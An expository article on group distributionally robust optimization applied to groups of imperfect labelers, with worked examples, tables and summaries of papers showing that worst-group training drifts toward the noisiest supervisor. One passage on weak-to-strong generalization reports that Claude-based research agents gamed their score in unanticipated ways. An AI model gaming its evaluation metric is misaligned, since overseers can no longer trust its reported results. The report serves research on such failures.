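# Worst-group training over groups of supervisors, and its sensitivity to label noise

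## Learning from several imperfect supervisors

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a machine learning model on data that fall into known groups. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average error over all the data. Group DRO minimizes the error on whichever group the model fits worst, so good results on a large group cannot make up for bad results on a small one. Researchers built the method for groups that differ in their inputs, such as photographs with different backgrounds, but the same algorithm also runs when each group consists of the examples that one person or one model has labeled. The group with the highest error may then be the one with the sloppiest labels, in which case group DRO will concentrate on label mistakes.

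### Where the labels come from

A training example pairs an input with a label. The student is the model being trained, and a supervisor (or labeler) is a person or model whose labels the student learns from. Accurate labels for a large dataset are expensive. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, attribute the popularity of crowdsourcing to this expense. Crowdsourcing splits the work among many people, even though some of them will do it badly. People are no longer the only labelers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, list models of different sizes, heuristic rules, language models acting as judges, and domain experts, several of which may label data for the same project at once.

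Supervisors may also be imperfect because the student is more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge as safe or dangerous. To study the problem with the models they had, the team at OpenAI let a small language model stand in for the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, and trained a much larger model on the result. For comparison they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their score is the performance gap recovered:

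$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

The fraction of the gap recovered is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it does as well as it would have with correct labels. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth.

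By 2026 the score had risen sharply in one setting. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week with a pair of small open models, and a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude then reached 0.97. Anthropic also described the agents gaming the score in ways nobody had anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain vanished on a production model.

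Those experiments give the student one supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used several weak models. They found that the basic method fails under distribution shift, when the data change between stages, with the student often doing worse than its supervisors. They instead learned how to combine the weak models while training the student, which assumes that some of them deserve more trust than others.

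### Pooled training

The simplest way to learn from several supervisors is to ignore who wrote which label. This method, pooled training, combines all the examples into one set and trains the student to minimize its average loss over that set. Textbooks call it empirical risk minimization (ERM). The loss measures how badly a prediction fits a label and, in the simplest version, is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

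Let $L_k(\theta)$ stand for the group loss: the average loss of a student with parameters $\theta$ on the examples that supervisor $k$ labeled. If supervisor $k$ supplied a fraction $p_k$ of the data, pooled training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_k p_k\, L_k(\theta).$$

A supervisor's influence therefore equals the share of the data it labeled, so a careless labeler who works fast has more influence than a careful one who works slowly.

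That sounds worse than it often is. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a supervisor gives the wrong one with probability $\eta$, independently for each example and regardless of the input. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a result of Angluin and Laird from 1988 that covers this case. A student with true error rate $r$ disagrees with the label when it is wrong and the label is sound, or when it is right and the supervisor flipped the label. Its disagreement rate is therefore

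$$r(1-\eta) + (1-r)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,r.$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the student with the lowest true error also has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels. However, noise shrinks the differences between students, so detecting them takes more examples. At $\eta = 30\%$, a gap of one percentage point between two students' true error rates becomes a gap of 0.4 points in expected disagreement. If several such supervisors label the same kind of inputs, the pool behaves like one supervisor whose flip rate is the weighted average of theirs.

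The result depends on the label flips being independent of the input. Pooled training has no comparable protection against systematic mistakes.

### The group DRO objective

Pooled training has another weakness, which is present even when every label is correct: a low average can conceal a high loss on a small group. Group DRO replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta).$$

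Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also write the problem in a weighted form,

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_k q_k\, L_k(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. One part of the algorithm adjusts the student to make the weighted loss small. The other part, the adversary, sets the weights to make it large. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group, and the two formulas agree. (In practice the algorithm shifts the weights a little at each step.) Pooled training has the same form with the weights fixed at $p_k$, which depend only on how many examples each group has. The adversary's weights depend on the losses.

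In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the method to large neural networks to stop them from relying on spurious correlations, or shortcuts that work for most training examples and fail for the rest. They formed a group for each combination of the correct label and a suspect feature of the input. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so that only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. With early stopping, the model from pooled training classified 6.7% of its worst group correctly, and the group DRO model classified 86.0% correctly, with almost the same average accuracy (93.8% for pooled training and 93.2% for group DRO). Pooled training to convergence reached 60.0% on its worst group.

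The labels here are trustworthy. A waterbird pictured in front of a forest is still labeled a waterbird, so a high loss on such pictures means the student has more to learn. Burns and colleagues list group DRO among the methods for known biases, and call weak supervision a particularly difficult version of the problem because the bias is unknown.

### When the groups are labelers

Dawson and Polikar describe data in which each supervisor labels a separate batch. Every item has only one label, and the project records who gave it. A vote therefore can't expose mistakes the way it can in conventional crowdsourcing, where several people label each item. Both the amount and the kind of error vary from labeler to labeler.

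Supervisor groups can differ in their inputs, as the Waterbirds groups do. For example, a hospital might send its hardest scans to its best radiologist, whose group would then have difficult inputs and excellent labels. Groups can also differ in how random the labels are and in which mistakes the labeler makes. The group loss combines all these differences into one number.

The simplest label noise is random flipping, in which the supervisor gives the wrong one of two labels with the same probability $\eta$, the flip rate, for every input. Under class-dependent noise, the probability depends on the true label. For example, a content moderator might miss 20% of abusive posts but wrongly flag only 2% of harmless ones. Diochnos also covers Massart noise, in which the flip rate is always below one half but varies between inputs because people find some harder than others.

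A systematic error is a mistake that a supervisor makes predictably on certain inputs, so a student can learn it. Dawson and Polikar include an extreme case, a bad-faith labeler who works out the most likely answer and then submits the second most likely.

These kinds of error have different effects on the noise floor, the lowest loss that any student could reach on a supervisor's labels. If a supervisor flips 15% of labels at random, a student that answers every question correctly will still disagree with 15% of those labels, and no student can expect to do better on new ones. Another supervisor might be equally accurate but make all of its errors on the longest 15% of inputs. A student can learn that rule and match every label, so the noise floor is zero. Random noise therefore keeps a group's loss high however good the student becomes, while a systematic error lets the loss fall as the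 student copies the mistake.

Burns and colleagues ran a very similar comparison. They trained linear classifiers on SciQ, a set of science questions, using internal features from a mid-sized language model. The supervisor had access to only some of the features and the student had all of them, so the student could reproduce each of the supervisor's mistakes. It reproduced many of them, and ended up little more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up close to that supervisor's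 accuracy before the flips.

This was a small synthetic test with linear models, but theory supports the same conclusion. For linear students and squared loss, Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' average error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the supervisors' large error lies outside what the student can represent.

### How much labelers differ

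Real labelers differ a great deal in accuracy, even on a single task. In *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), 20 student assistants identified animals in about 10,500 photographs. The researchers chose the 15 classes because they resemble one another, as leopards do jaguars and hares do rabbits. The assistants gave 52,795 annotations, of which 67.3% were correct. Accuracy per person averaged 65.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points. Each person labeled an average of about 2,600 images, so chance explains only about one point of that spread. Some of the rest arose because the researchers gave certain assistants extra tutorials on particular animals to create different levels of expertise.

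Other datasets that Herde and colleagues tabulate show that the spread does not depend on such tutorials. It was 17.2 points among 203 people who judged the sentiment of tweets and 24.4 points among 42 people who named genres of music, although chance plays a larger part here because many of those people labeled few items. Among 747 people who sorted small pictures into ten everyday categories, the spread was only 6.1 points.

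The dopanim assistants also made different mistakes. One was expert at telling insects apart but struggled with squirrels, while another was better on squirrels but confused the insects more often. Some of the error was also random. Each assistant saw some images twice, and those who contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate. This suggests that low accuracy went with a high noise floor in this dataset, though it does not measure the floor for any one person.

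A simple case isolates the effect of that randomness. Supervisors A, B and C each assign one of two possible labels to the same number of examples, drawn from the same kind of inputs. Their only errors are random flips, at rates of 5%, 15% and 30%. This range is unremarkable next to the dopanim figures. The table gives their noise floors for two common losses. One is the share of labels that the student fails to match. The other is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student assigned to the label. At flip rate $\eta$, the floor for log loss is $-\eta\ln\eta-(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$.

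| Supervisor | Flip rate η | Noise floor, share of labels not matched | Noise floor, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 0.199 |
| B | 15% | 15% | 0.423 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0.611 |

A student that always gave the two labels even odds would have a log loss of 0.693, so C's labels allow only a small improvement on guessing. To reach the floor, a student must give the correct answer a probability of 70% on C's labels and 95% on A's.

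Pooled training works well with these three supervisors. Their average flip rate is 16.7%, well under one half, so with enough data the student that best fits the pooled labels is also the one that best fits the truth. Group DRO, however, would concentrate on C's group even if the student answered every question correctly, because the three group losses would be 5%, 15% and 30%. C's inputs are no harder than A's, but the objective contains only the losses, so it treats C's group as it would treat the waterbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues mention a variant for groups with unequal noise, which replaces each loss with its excess over the best attainable one. Without such a correction, group DRO can end up training on the noisy group alone, as it did in a small simulation in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) with 20% of the labels flipped in one of three groups.

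## How the weight moves to the noisiest supervisor

After each measurement of the group losses, the adversary shifts a little weight toward the groups with higher loss, and these shifts compound. If one group's loss stays high because its labels are random, its weight keeps growing.

### The weight update

Zhang and colleagues set out a standard version of the algorithm. All groups start with equal weight, and each round has three steps:

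1. The algorithm draws one example from every group and computes the student's loss on it.
2. It multiplies each group's weight by exp(s × loss), where the step size s sets how strongly the weights react. It then divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
3. It changes the student's parameters slightly, in the direction that most reduces the weighted loss.

Written with the average loss of each group in place of the loss on a single example, the two updates are

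$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{sL_k(\theta)}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{sL_j(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda \sum_k q_k \nabla L_k(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the student's own step size and the gradient $\nabla L_k$ is the direction in which the loss on group $k$ rises fastest.

The weight update is Hedge, a procedure Freund and Schapire published in 1997. People normally use it to find the best of several options, such as forecasters, by moving weight away from those with high losses. Group DRO reverses the sign, so the same procedure finds the worst option.

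Because the updates multiply, the ratio of two weights depends on the whole history of the losses. If supervisors A and C start with equal weight, then after $T$ rounds

$$\frac{q_C}{q_A} = \exp\Big(s\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L_C(\theta_t)-L_A(\theta_t)\big]\Big).$$

In the Waterbirds data, extra weight on waterbirds in front of forests helps the student recognize them. The gap in loss then narrows, and the sum grows more slowly or stops growing. A gap caused by random labels remains however long the student trains, so the sum keeps growing, and the step size only determines how fast. At a step size of 0.01, a lasting gap of 0.2 gives C about 7 times A's weight after 1,000 rounds and about 22,000 times after 5,000.

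Some versions use the weights as sampling probabilities. In *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues (2022) sample one group per round this way and update the student on a single example from it. If C had 96% of the weight, 24 of every 25 training examples would carry C's labels.

### A game between the student and the adversary

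Soma and colleagues describe the procedure as a two-player zero-sum game: whatever the student gains, the adversary loses.

The game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The adversary then puts all the weight on groups that tie for the highest loss, and the student's parameters minimize the loss under those weights. Ordinary training could therefore have produced the same student if the groups had been mixed in the right fixed proportions. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such a mixture exists when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has no separate local minima. In that case, group DRO amounts to pooled training on a mixture that the adversary selects.

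Neural network losses are not convex, so the equivalence can fail. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.0. Under some technical conditions, there is still a mixture for which the weighted gradient at the group DRO solution is zero. Ordinary training on that mixture could stop at this solution, but it might instead find one with a lower weighted loss.

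For convex losses, there are also guarantees on how quickly an algorithm solves the worst-group problem. Zhang and colleagues average the student's parameters over all $T$ rounds and show that the average's worst-group loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$, where $m$ is the number of groups. The total number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to $m$. The bound for the original algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, which updates on one randomly chosen group per round, grows roughly with $m^2$. When the worst group is the one with the noisiest labels, a faster algorithm only reaches that group's solution sooner.

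### The mixture for supervisors A, B and C

For the three supervisors with flip rates of 5%, 15% and 30%, a short calculation gives the mixture. Suppose that the student has learned the task and assigns the correct label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ on every input. Its log loss on the labels of supervisor $k$, whose flip rate is $\eta_k$, is

$$L_k = -(1-\eta_k)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \eta_k\ln\varepsilon = -\ln(1-\varepsilon) + \eta_k \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

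The first term on the right is the same for every supervisor. The second term is the flip rate times the logarithm of the student's odds on the correct label, which is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Any student that favors the correct label therefore has a higher loss on a noisier supervisor.

The gap between C and A is 0.25 times the log odds that the student gives the correct label. It is 0.74 when the student gives that label a probability of 95%, 0.21 at 70%, and zero only at 50%. Learning the task better widens the gap because it makes the student more confident, and the student can narrow the gap only by becoming less confident.

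C has the highest loss for every $\varepsilon$ below one half, so the student can lower the maximum only by fitting C. C's loss is lowest at $\varepsilon = 0.30$, which is C's flip rate. The losses there are about 0.40 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.61 for C. Since 0.61 is C's noise floor, no student could have a lower maximum. The equilibrium mixture puts all its weight on C.

The next table shows how the weights reach that point. We assume that the student fully adapts to the current weights before each update, so $\varepsilon$ equals the weighted average of the flip rates. The step size is 1, which is large. At 0.01, the same path would take about a hundred times as many updates.

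| Weight updates | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Student's probability for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 41% | 82% |
| 5 | 11% | 23% | 66% | 76% |
| 10 | 4% | 13% | 83% | 73% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 4% | 96% | 71% |

The top row is also the result of pooled training, since the three supervisors labeled equal numbers of examples. Comparing it with the group DRO solution shows what the student loses by fitting C better.

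| Log loss on | Pooled training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| A's labels | 0.263 | 0.399 |
| B's labels | 0.424 | 0.484 |
| C's labels | 0.665 | 0.611 |
| Correct labels | 0.182 | 0.357 |

Group DRO lowers the loss on C's labels by 0.054 and raises the loss on A's by 0.136. The loss on the correct labels, presumably the one that matters for the project, almost doubles.

A fourth supervisor, D, who chooses labels by flipping a coin, would make things much worse. Every student has a log loss of at least 0.693 on D's labels, and only a student that gives even odds on every input achieves this minimum. Group DRO would therefore select a student that has learned nothing, even if D were one labeler among a thousand. Soma and colleagues warn more generally that a few "outlier" groups can make the group DRO objective trivial. A student trained on pooled labels from A, B, C and D in equal shares would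 still give the correct label a probability of 75%.

### When one supervisor determines the solution

C got all the weight because A, B and C agree about which label is more likely for each input and differ only in how often they make errors. Supervisors can also disagree systematically. With squared loss, it is easy to see how much disagreement is needed to keep the noisiest supervisor from getting all the weight.

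Suppose that the labels are numbers, such as essay grades. Let $m_k(x)$ be the grade that supervisor $k$ would give essay $x$ on average if it graded the essay many times, and let $v_k$ be the variance of its grades around that average. The loss of a student $f$ is then

$$L_k(f) = v_k + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-m_k(x))^2\big].$$

The first term is supervisor $k$'s noise floor. Training can reduce only the second term, which measures how far the student is from the supervisor's average grades.

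Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, use this split to work out when a single group determines the result for linear students. Let $\beta_k$ be the parameters of the best linear student for supervisor $k$ alone, and let $\sigma_k^2$ be the loss that remains at $\beta_k$. The group DRO solution is exactly $\beta_k$ if

$$\sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \lVert\beta_k-\beta_l\rVert^2 + \sigma_l^2 \quad\text{for every other supervisor } l.$$

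Here $\lVert\beta_k-\beta_l\rVert^2$ is the average squared difference between the two students' predictions on supervisor $l$'s inputs. (The paper's text has this condition, with a maximum over the other groups. Its summary table prints a minimum, which would not be enough.)

The right-hand side is the loss that supervisor $k$'s own student has on supervisor $l$'s labels. The condition therefore holds when $k$'s student fits every other supervisor's labels at least as well as it fits $k$'s. Its largest loss is then $\sigma_k^2$. No linear student can have a smaller loss on supervisor $k$, so none can have a smaller maximum loss. If the inequality fails for some $l$, the adversary can increase the loss by moving weight from $k$ to $l$, and the resulting student usually lies somewhere between the supervisors.

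The noisiest supervisor can determine the solution alone even when its average labels are far from the others'. Suppose two teachers grade essays out of 100, and their grades have standard deviations of 10 and 4 points. The variances are 100 and 16, so the noisier teacher alone determines the solution until their average grades differ by more than the square root of 84, or about 9 points. If the other teacher is accurate on average, the noisier one could be 8 points too generous on every essay, and the student would learn to be 8 points too generous.

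The same check works for A, B and C if the labels are coded as 0 and 1. The labels then have variance $\eta(1-\eta)$, which is 0.21 for C. A student that predicts C's averages has squared loss 0.11 on A's labels and 0.15 on B's. Both are below 0.21, so C determines the solution under squared loss too.

The condition does not depend on each supervisor's share of the data, so a labeler who supplies 1% of the labels can determine the entire result by being noisy enough. The term $\sigma_k^2$ includes both randomness and any pattern in the supervisor's labels that a linear student can't represent. A perfectly consistent expert who relies on a complicated rule could therefore determine the result in the same way as a careless labeler.

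The problem is not limited to linear students. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) study the worst case over general families of data distributions in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They conclude that when noise levels differ across distributions, distributionally robust training tends to focus on a distribution with a lot of noise.

### Experiments with a noisy group

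Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi tested this directly in *Focus on the Common Good*. They generated inputs with two features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and set the label to 1 when the features added up to more than zero. The three groups had 450, 450 and 100 examples. In the first group, they flipped a random 20% of the training labels. The groups were otherwise alike, and the test labels were all correct.

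The experiment used linear classifiers, trained for 400 passes through the data. A linear classifier can't bend its boundary around individual flipped labels, so the loss on the first group stayed above the loss on the other groups, and group DRO trained only on the first group. The small group of 100 clean examples, which worst-group training should protect, got no weight.

For comparison, they used their own algorithm, which trains on whichever group's gradient does most to reduce the average loss over all groups. Over six runs, the worst group's test log loss averaged 0.35 (standard deviation 0.03) with group DRO and 0.25 (standard deviation 0.02) with their algorithm. Group DRO's classifiers also varied more from run to run, with a variance in the learned parameters, after rescaling, of 1.88 against 0.32.

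Most of group DRO's loss here probably comes from underconfident predictions. With unlimited data, the best linear classifier for labels with 20% random flips would put the boundary in exactly the right place and classify every test input correctly. Its log loss on correct labels would still be about 0.36, close to the measured 0.35, because fitting the noisy labels would make its predictions less confident. The variation between runs suggests that some classifiers also had the boundary at the wrong angle, as expected with a few hundred noisy examples.

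Piratla and colleagues repeated the test with images of handwritten digits from MNIST, training a neural network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The groups had 4,900, 4,900 and 200 images, and they "randomly flipped" all the labels in the first group. Accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs, was 85.9% with group DRO and 88.8% with their alternative, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points for each.

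This time the student gave more wrong answers, so the harm was not limited to its confidence. But the harm was smaller than it would probably have been if the first group had taken all the weight. If the flipping left no information in that group's labels, a student trained only on them would have scored about 50%. The clean groups must have contributed, and the researchers also used a clean validation set to choose among settings and saved versions of the model. A network can also memorize noisy labels, which changes the losses the adversary receives.

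Neither test included pooled training, so they show only that group DRO did worse than one particular alternative. The paper does compare group DRO with pooled training on real data, and two of its datasets plausibly have uneven label quality. In PovertyMap, a model predicts an area's wealth from satellite images, and the correct answers come from household surveys, whose quality varies by country. For the worst region, the correlation between predicted and measured wealth was 0.39 under group DRO and 0.45 under pooled training in countries outside the training data, and 0.54 and 0.57 in countries within it. In FMoW, a model identifies land use from satellite images, and the researchers expect the accuracy of the human labels to differ between regions. Worst-region accuracy was 30.8% with group DRO and 32.3% with pooled training.

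On PovertyMap, the gap within the training countries is much smaller than the variation between runs, and the gap outside them is about equal to it. The FMoW gap is somewhat larger than the variation between runs. The regions also differ in much more than label quality, and FMoW's training groups were years, but its evaluation compared regions. The results fit the noise explanation but are weak evidence for it. On a fourth dataset, of online comments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, so worst-group training can still be very useful when the groups differ in other ways.

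### What the student loses

With enough data and flips that are equally likely for every input, a student trained only on C still chooses the right label. It gives that label a probability of 70%, which is above one half. The damage is that the probability describes C's reliability and says little about how sure anyone should be of the answer. Suppose that a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever the model is less than 80% sure. A model from pooled training on A, B and C would be 83% sure of each answer and would send none of the scans. The group DRO model would send every one, although both models give the same correct answers. (The pooled model's confidence is also too low, since it is always right in this example.)

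Training on C also takes many more labels. Diochnos gives a number that is always sufficient, in a theorem that goes back to Angluin and Laird. Suppose that training picks the student that best fits the labels from a finite set $H$, and that one student in $H$ is always correct. To make sure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the chosen student's true error rate is below $\alpha$, it is enough to have

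$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\alpha^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

labels with flip rate $\eta$. The shrinkage factor $1-2\eta$ enters squared because the number of examples needed to detect a difference between two students grows with the inverse of its square.

Learning from A takes 1.2 times as many labels as learning from perfect labels. The factor is 2.0 for B and 6.25 for C, and it would be 100 for a supervisor with a flip rate of 45%. For a pool of labelers, the factor depends on the average flip rate, so it is 2.25 for A, B and C together. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) states the corresponding bound for examples that go to randomly chosen workers.

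Suppose there are a million candidate students, the target error rate is 5% and the allowed chance of failure is 5%. By the formula, training needs about 14,000 labels if all of them are correct, 31,500 if they come from the pool and 87,500 if they come from C alone. If C supplies only a third of the labels, the project would have to collect about 262,500 in total to get enough from C, more than eight times as many as pooled training requires.

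These guarantees are for the worst case, and real training often needs far fewer labels. However, *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, so for some sets of students and some data, every learning method needs the extra labels to deal with the noise. The proof covers quantum computers, which can do anything an ordinary computer can, so the bound also applies to ordinary learning.

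The student can also learn wrong answers that more data will not fix. Suppose that on a tenth of the inputs C's flip rate is 55% instead of 30%, perhaps because C misunderstands an instruction, while A and B label as before. The student that best fits C's labels still has lower losses on A and B than on C, so group DRO selects it. That student gets all of those inputs wrong, because C usually mislabels them. A student trained on the pooled labels gets them right, because the average flip rate there across A, B and C is 25%.

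### Tests with labelers as the groups

No published experiment seems to run group DRO with weak supervisors as the groups, though several papers come close. The evidence that weight moves to the noisier groups comes from the mathematics above and from groups that are noisy for other reasons, such as those of Piratla and colleagues.

*Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) combines worst-case training with labels from several annotators. Its adversary chooses among possible distributions of the true label given the annotators' labels, not among the annotators themselves, so an unreliable annotator can't receive all the weight as C does.

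Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, did use annotators as groups, but with the opposite aim. Their objective has a setting $t$, called the tilt, and for groups it is

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\sum_k p_k\, e^{tL_k(\theta)}\Big).$$

This approaches pooled training as $t$ approaches zero, and group DRO as $t$ grows. Each group's weight in the gradient is proportional to $p_k e^{tL_k}$, which resembles the adversary's exponential update. A negative $t$ takes weight away from groups with high loss.

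The researchers simulated 100 annotators for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Twenty were always right, and the other eighty chose labels at random. With a tilt of −2, the student reached 82.5% accuracy, the same as a student trained without the eighty random annotators. An earlier method designed for unreliable annotators reached 77.7% in the same setup.

The exponential weights explain why this worked. For labels chosen at random from ten categories, the average log loss is at least 2.3. If the student's loss on the accurate annotators is close to zero, a tilt of −2 gives each of them at least about 100 times the weight of a random annotator. A tilt of +2 would reverse that ratio. Exact group DRO would treat the random annotators as it treated the coin-flipping supervisor D, so the student would give each of the ten categories a probability of one tenth. The group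 DRO result is a calculation, since the experiment used a negative tilt.

The nearest evidence on weak models as supervisors comes from Jeon and colleagues, whose method learns how to combine them. It gave more weight to the more accurate models and outperformed the alternatives by over 30% on tasks where the data had shifted. Group DRO would probably shift weight toward the less accurate models whenever their mistakes are random.

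## Telling hard inputs from unreliable labels

A, B and C labeled the same kind of inputs, so a higher loss could only come from noisier labels. If one labeler gets the hard cases and another gets the easy ones, the losses also depend on how hard the inputs are, and the adversary receives only the combined loss for each labeler.

### Three causes of a high loss

Consider the essay graders again. Let $t(x)$ be the correct grade for essay $x$, and let $b_k(x)=m_k(x)-t(x)$ be the amount by which supervisor $k$'s average grade for that essay is too high. If the variance $v_k(x)$ can differ from essay to essay, the loss of a student $f$ is

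$$L_k(f) = \mathbb{E}_k[v_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}_k\big[(f(x)-t(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_k[b_k(x)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_k\big[(f(x)-t(x))\,b_k(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over the essays that supervisor $k$ graded. The first term is again the noise floor. The second is the student's own error, which is large when the essays are hard for it, and the third is the supervisor's systematic error. The last term reduces the loss of a student that makes the same mistakes as the supervisor.

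Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use a similar split to find out why a model predicts worse for some groups of people than for others. They leave biased labels aside and divide each group's loss into noise, bias and variance. More information about each case can reduce the noise, a more flexible model can reduce the bias, and more training examples can reduce the variance. Retraining on resampled data gives an estimate of the variance. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate, and without further assumptions about the data, no estimate of the noise is guaranteed to converge on the right value.

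### Equal losses from different causes

Suppose that the hospital's best radiologist, who gets the hardest scans, mislabels 2% of them at random, while a careless labeler gets the routine scans and mislabels 20% at random. The student is wrong about 20% of the hard scans and 2% of the routine ones. The disagreement rate, $r+\eta-2r\eta$, is symmetric in the student's error rate $r$ and the flip rate $\eta$, so the student disagrees with each labeler on the same share of that labeler's scans, 21.2%.

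The table also includes a labeler who consistently applies an outdated rule, which gives the wrong answer for 21.2% of that labeler's scans. The student currently gets all of those scans right.

| Labeler | Student's error rate now | Disagreement now | Lowest possible disagreement | Student's error rate after fitting the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, hard scans | 20% | 21.2% | 2% | 0% |
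| Careless labeler, routine scans | 2% | 21.2% | 20% | 0% |
| Labeler with the outdated rule | 0% | 21.2% | 0% | 21.2% |

Further training on the expert's scans could correct 20 mistakes per 100 scans. On the careless labeler's scans it could correct only 2 per 100, and on the outdated labeler's scans it would teach the student new mistakes. Any rule that sets weights from these disagreement rates alone must treat the three labelers alike. Log loss doesn't help if the student is equally confident in all its answers, because the loss then depends only on the disagreement rate.

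### Evidence from federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own labeled examples, and a central server averages the copies. A client is therefore much like a supervisor group, and the server often has little besides the losses to use when deciding how much weight to give each client.

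Some methods treat a high loss as a sign of bad data. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, assume that corrupted clients have higher losses. Their server ignores any client whose loss exceeds the average among the best-fitting clients by more than a threshold. When they shuffled the labels of half the clients on CIFAR-10, the shared model reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 47.0% under ordinary averaging. But they had given every client a similar mix of images, so little besides corruption could have raised one client's loss above the others. The method also worked on handwriting data with a different writer for each client (81% accuracy, compared with 40% under ordinary averaging), probably because shuffled labels raise the loss far more than unusual handwriting does.

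Fair methods do the opposite and favor clients with high losses. In *AdaFed*, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2024) update the shared model so that the highest losses fall fastest. They warn that fair methods are not robust to wrong labels, but their own test of this is weak. On a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, many of them mislabeled, AdaFed and ordinary averaging both had an average accuracy about two points below that of a method that corrects labels. But AdaFed raised accuracy for the worst tenth of clients from 43.1% to 49.9%, so favoring high losses seems to have done more good than harm there.

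Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, put hard inputs and wrong labels into the same experiment. They divided CIFAR-10 among 50 simulated clients, and a set of brain scans and a set of skin images among 20 clients each. To create clients with rare data, they added random noise to the images of 10% of the CIFAR-10 clients and 20% of the medical ones, leaving the labels correct. They then flipped labels at some of the other clients:

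| Dataset | Share of clients with wrong labels, and share of their labels flipped |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% of clients, all labels; 40%, 80% of labels; 60%, 50% of labels |
| Brain scans | 10% of clients, all labels; 20%, 80% of labels; 40%, 60% of labels |
| Skin images | 10% of clients, all labels |

Clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both had higher losses than the rest, and the two groups' losses overlapped. On the brain scans, a fairness method gave both groups extra weight. Combining it with a method designed to resist wrong labels reduced the weight of both groups.

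The next table gives results for the settings where the mislabeled clients had all their labels flipped. The researchers tested each model on images with and without the added noise, and the table shows the lower of the two accuracies.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Brain scans | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 64.0% | 74.4% | 37.8% |
| q-FedAvg (fair) | 65.7% | 75.4% | 43.4% |
| q-FedAvg with Median (robust) | 63.1% | 73.0% | 38.7% |
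| FedGA (fair) | 58.5% | 75.4% | 48.0% |
| FedGA with FedCorr (robust) | 45.1% | 75.9% | 22.7% |
| FedISM (fair) | 69.1% | 72.9% | 37.4% |
| FedISM with FedNoRo (robust) | 76.5% | 68.8% | 29.2% |
| FedPCA | 79.8% | 80.2% | 54.4% |

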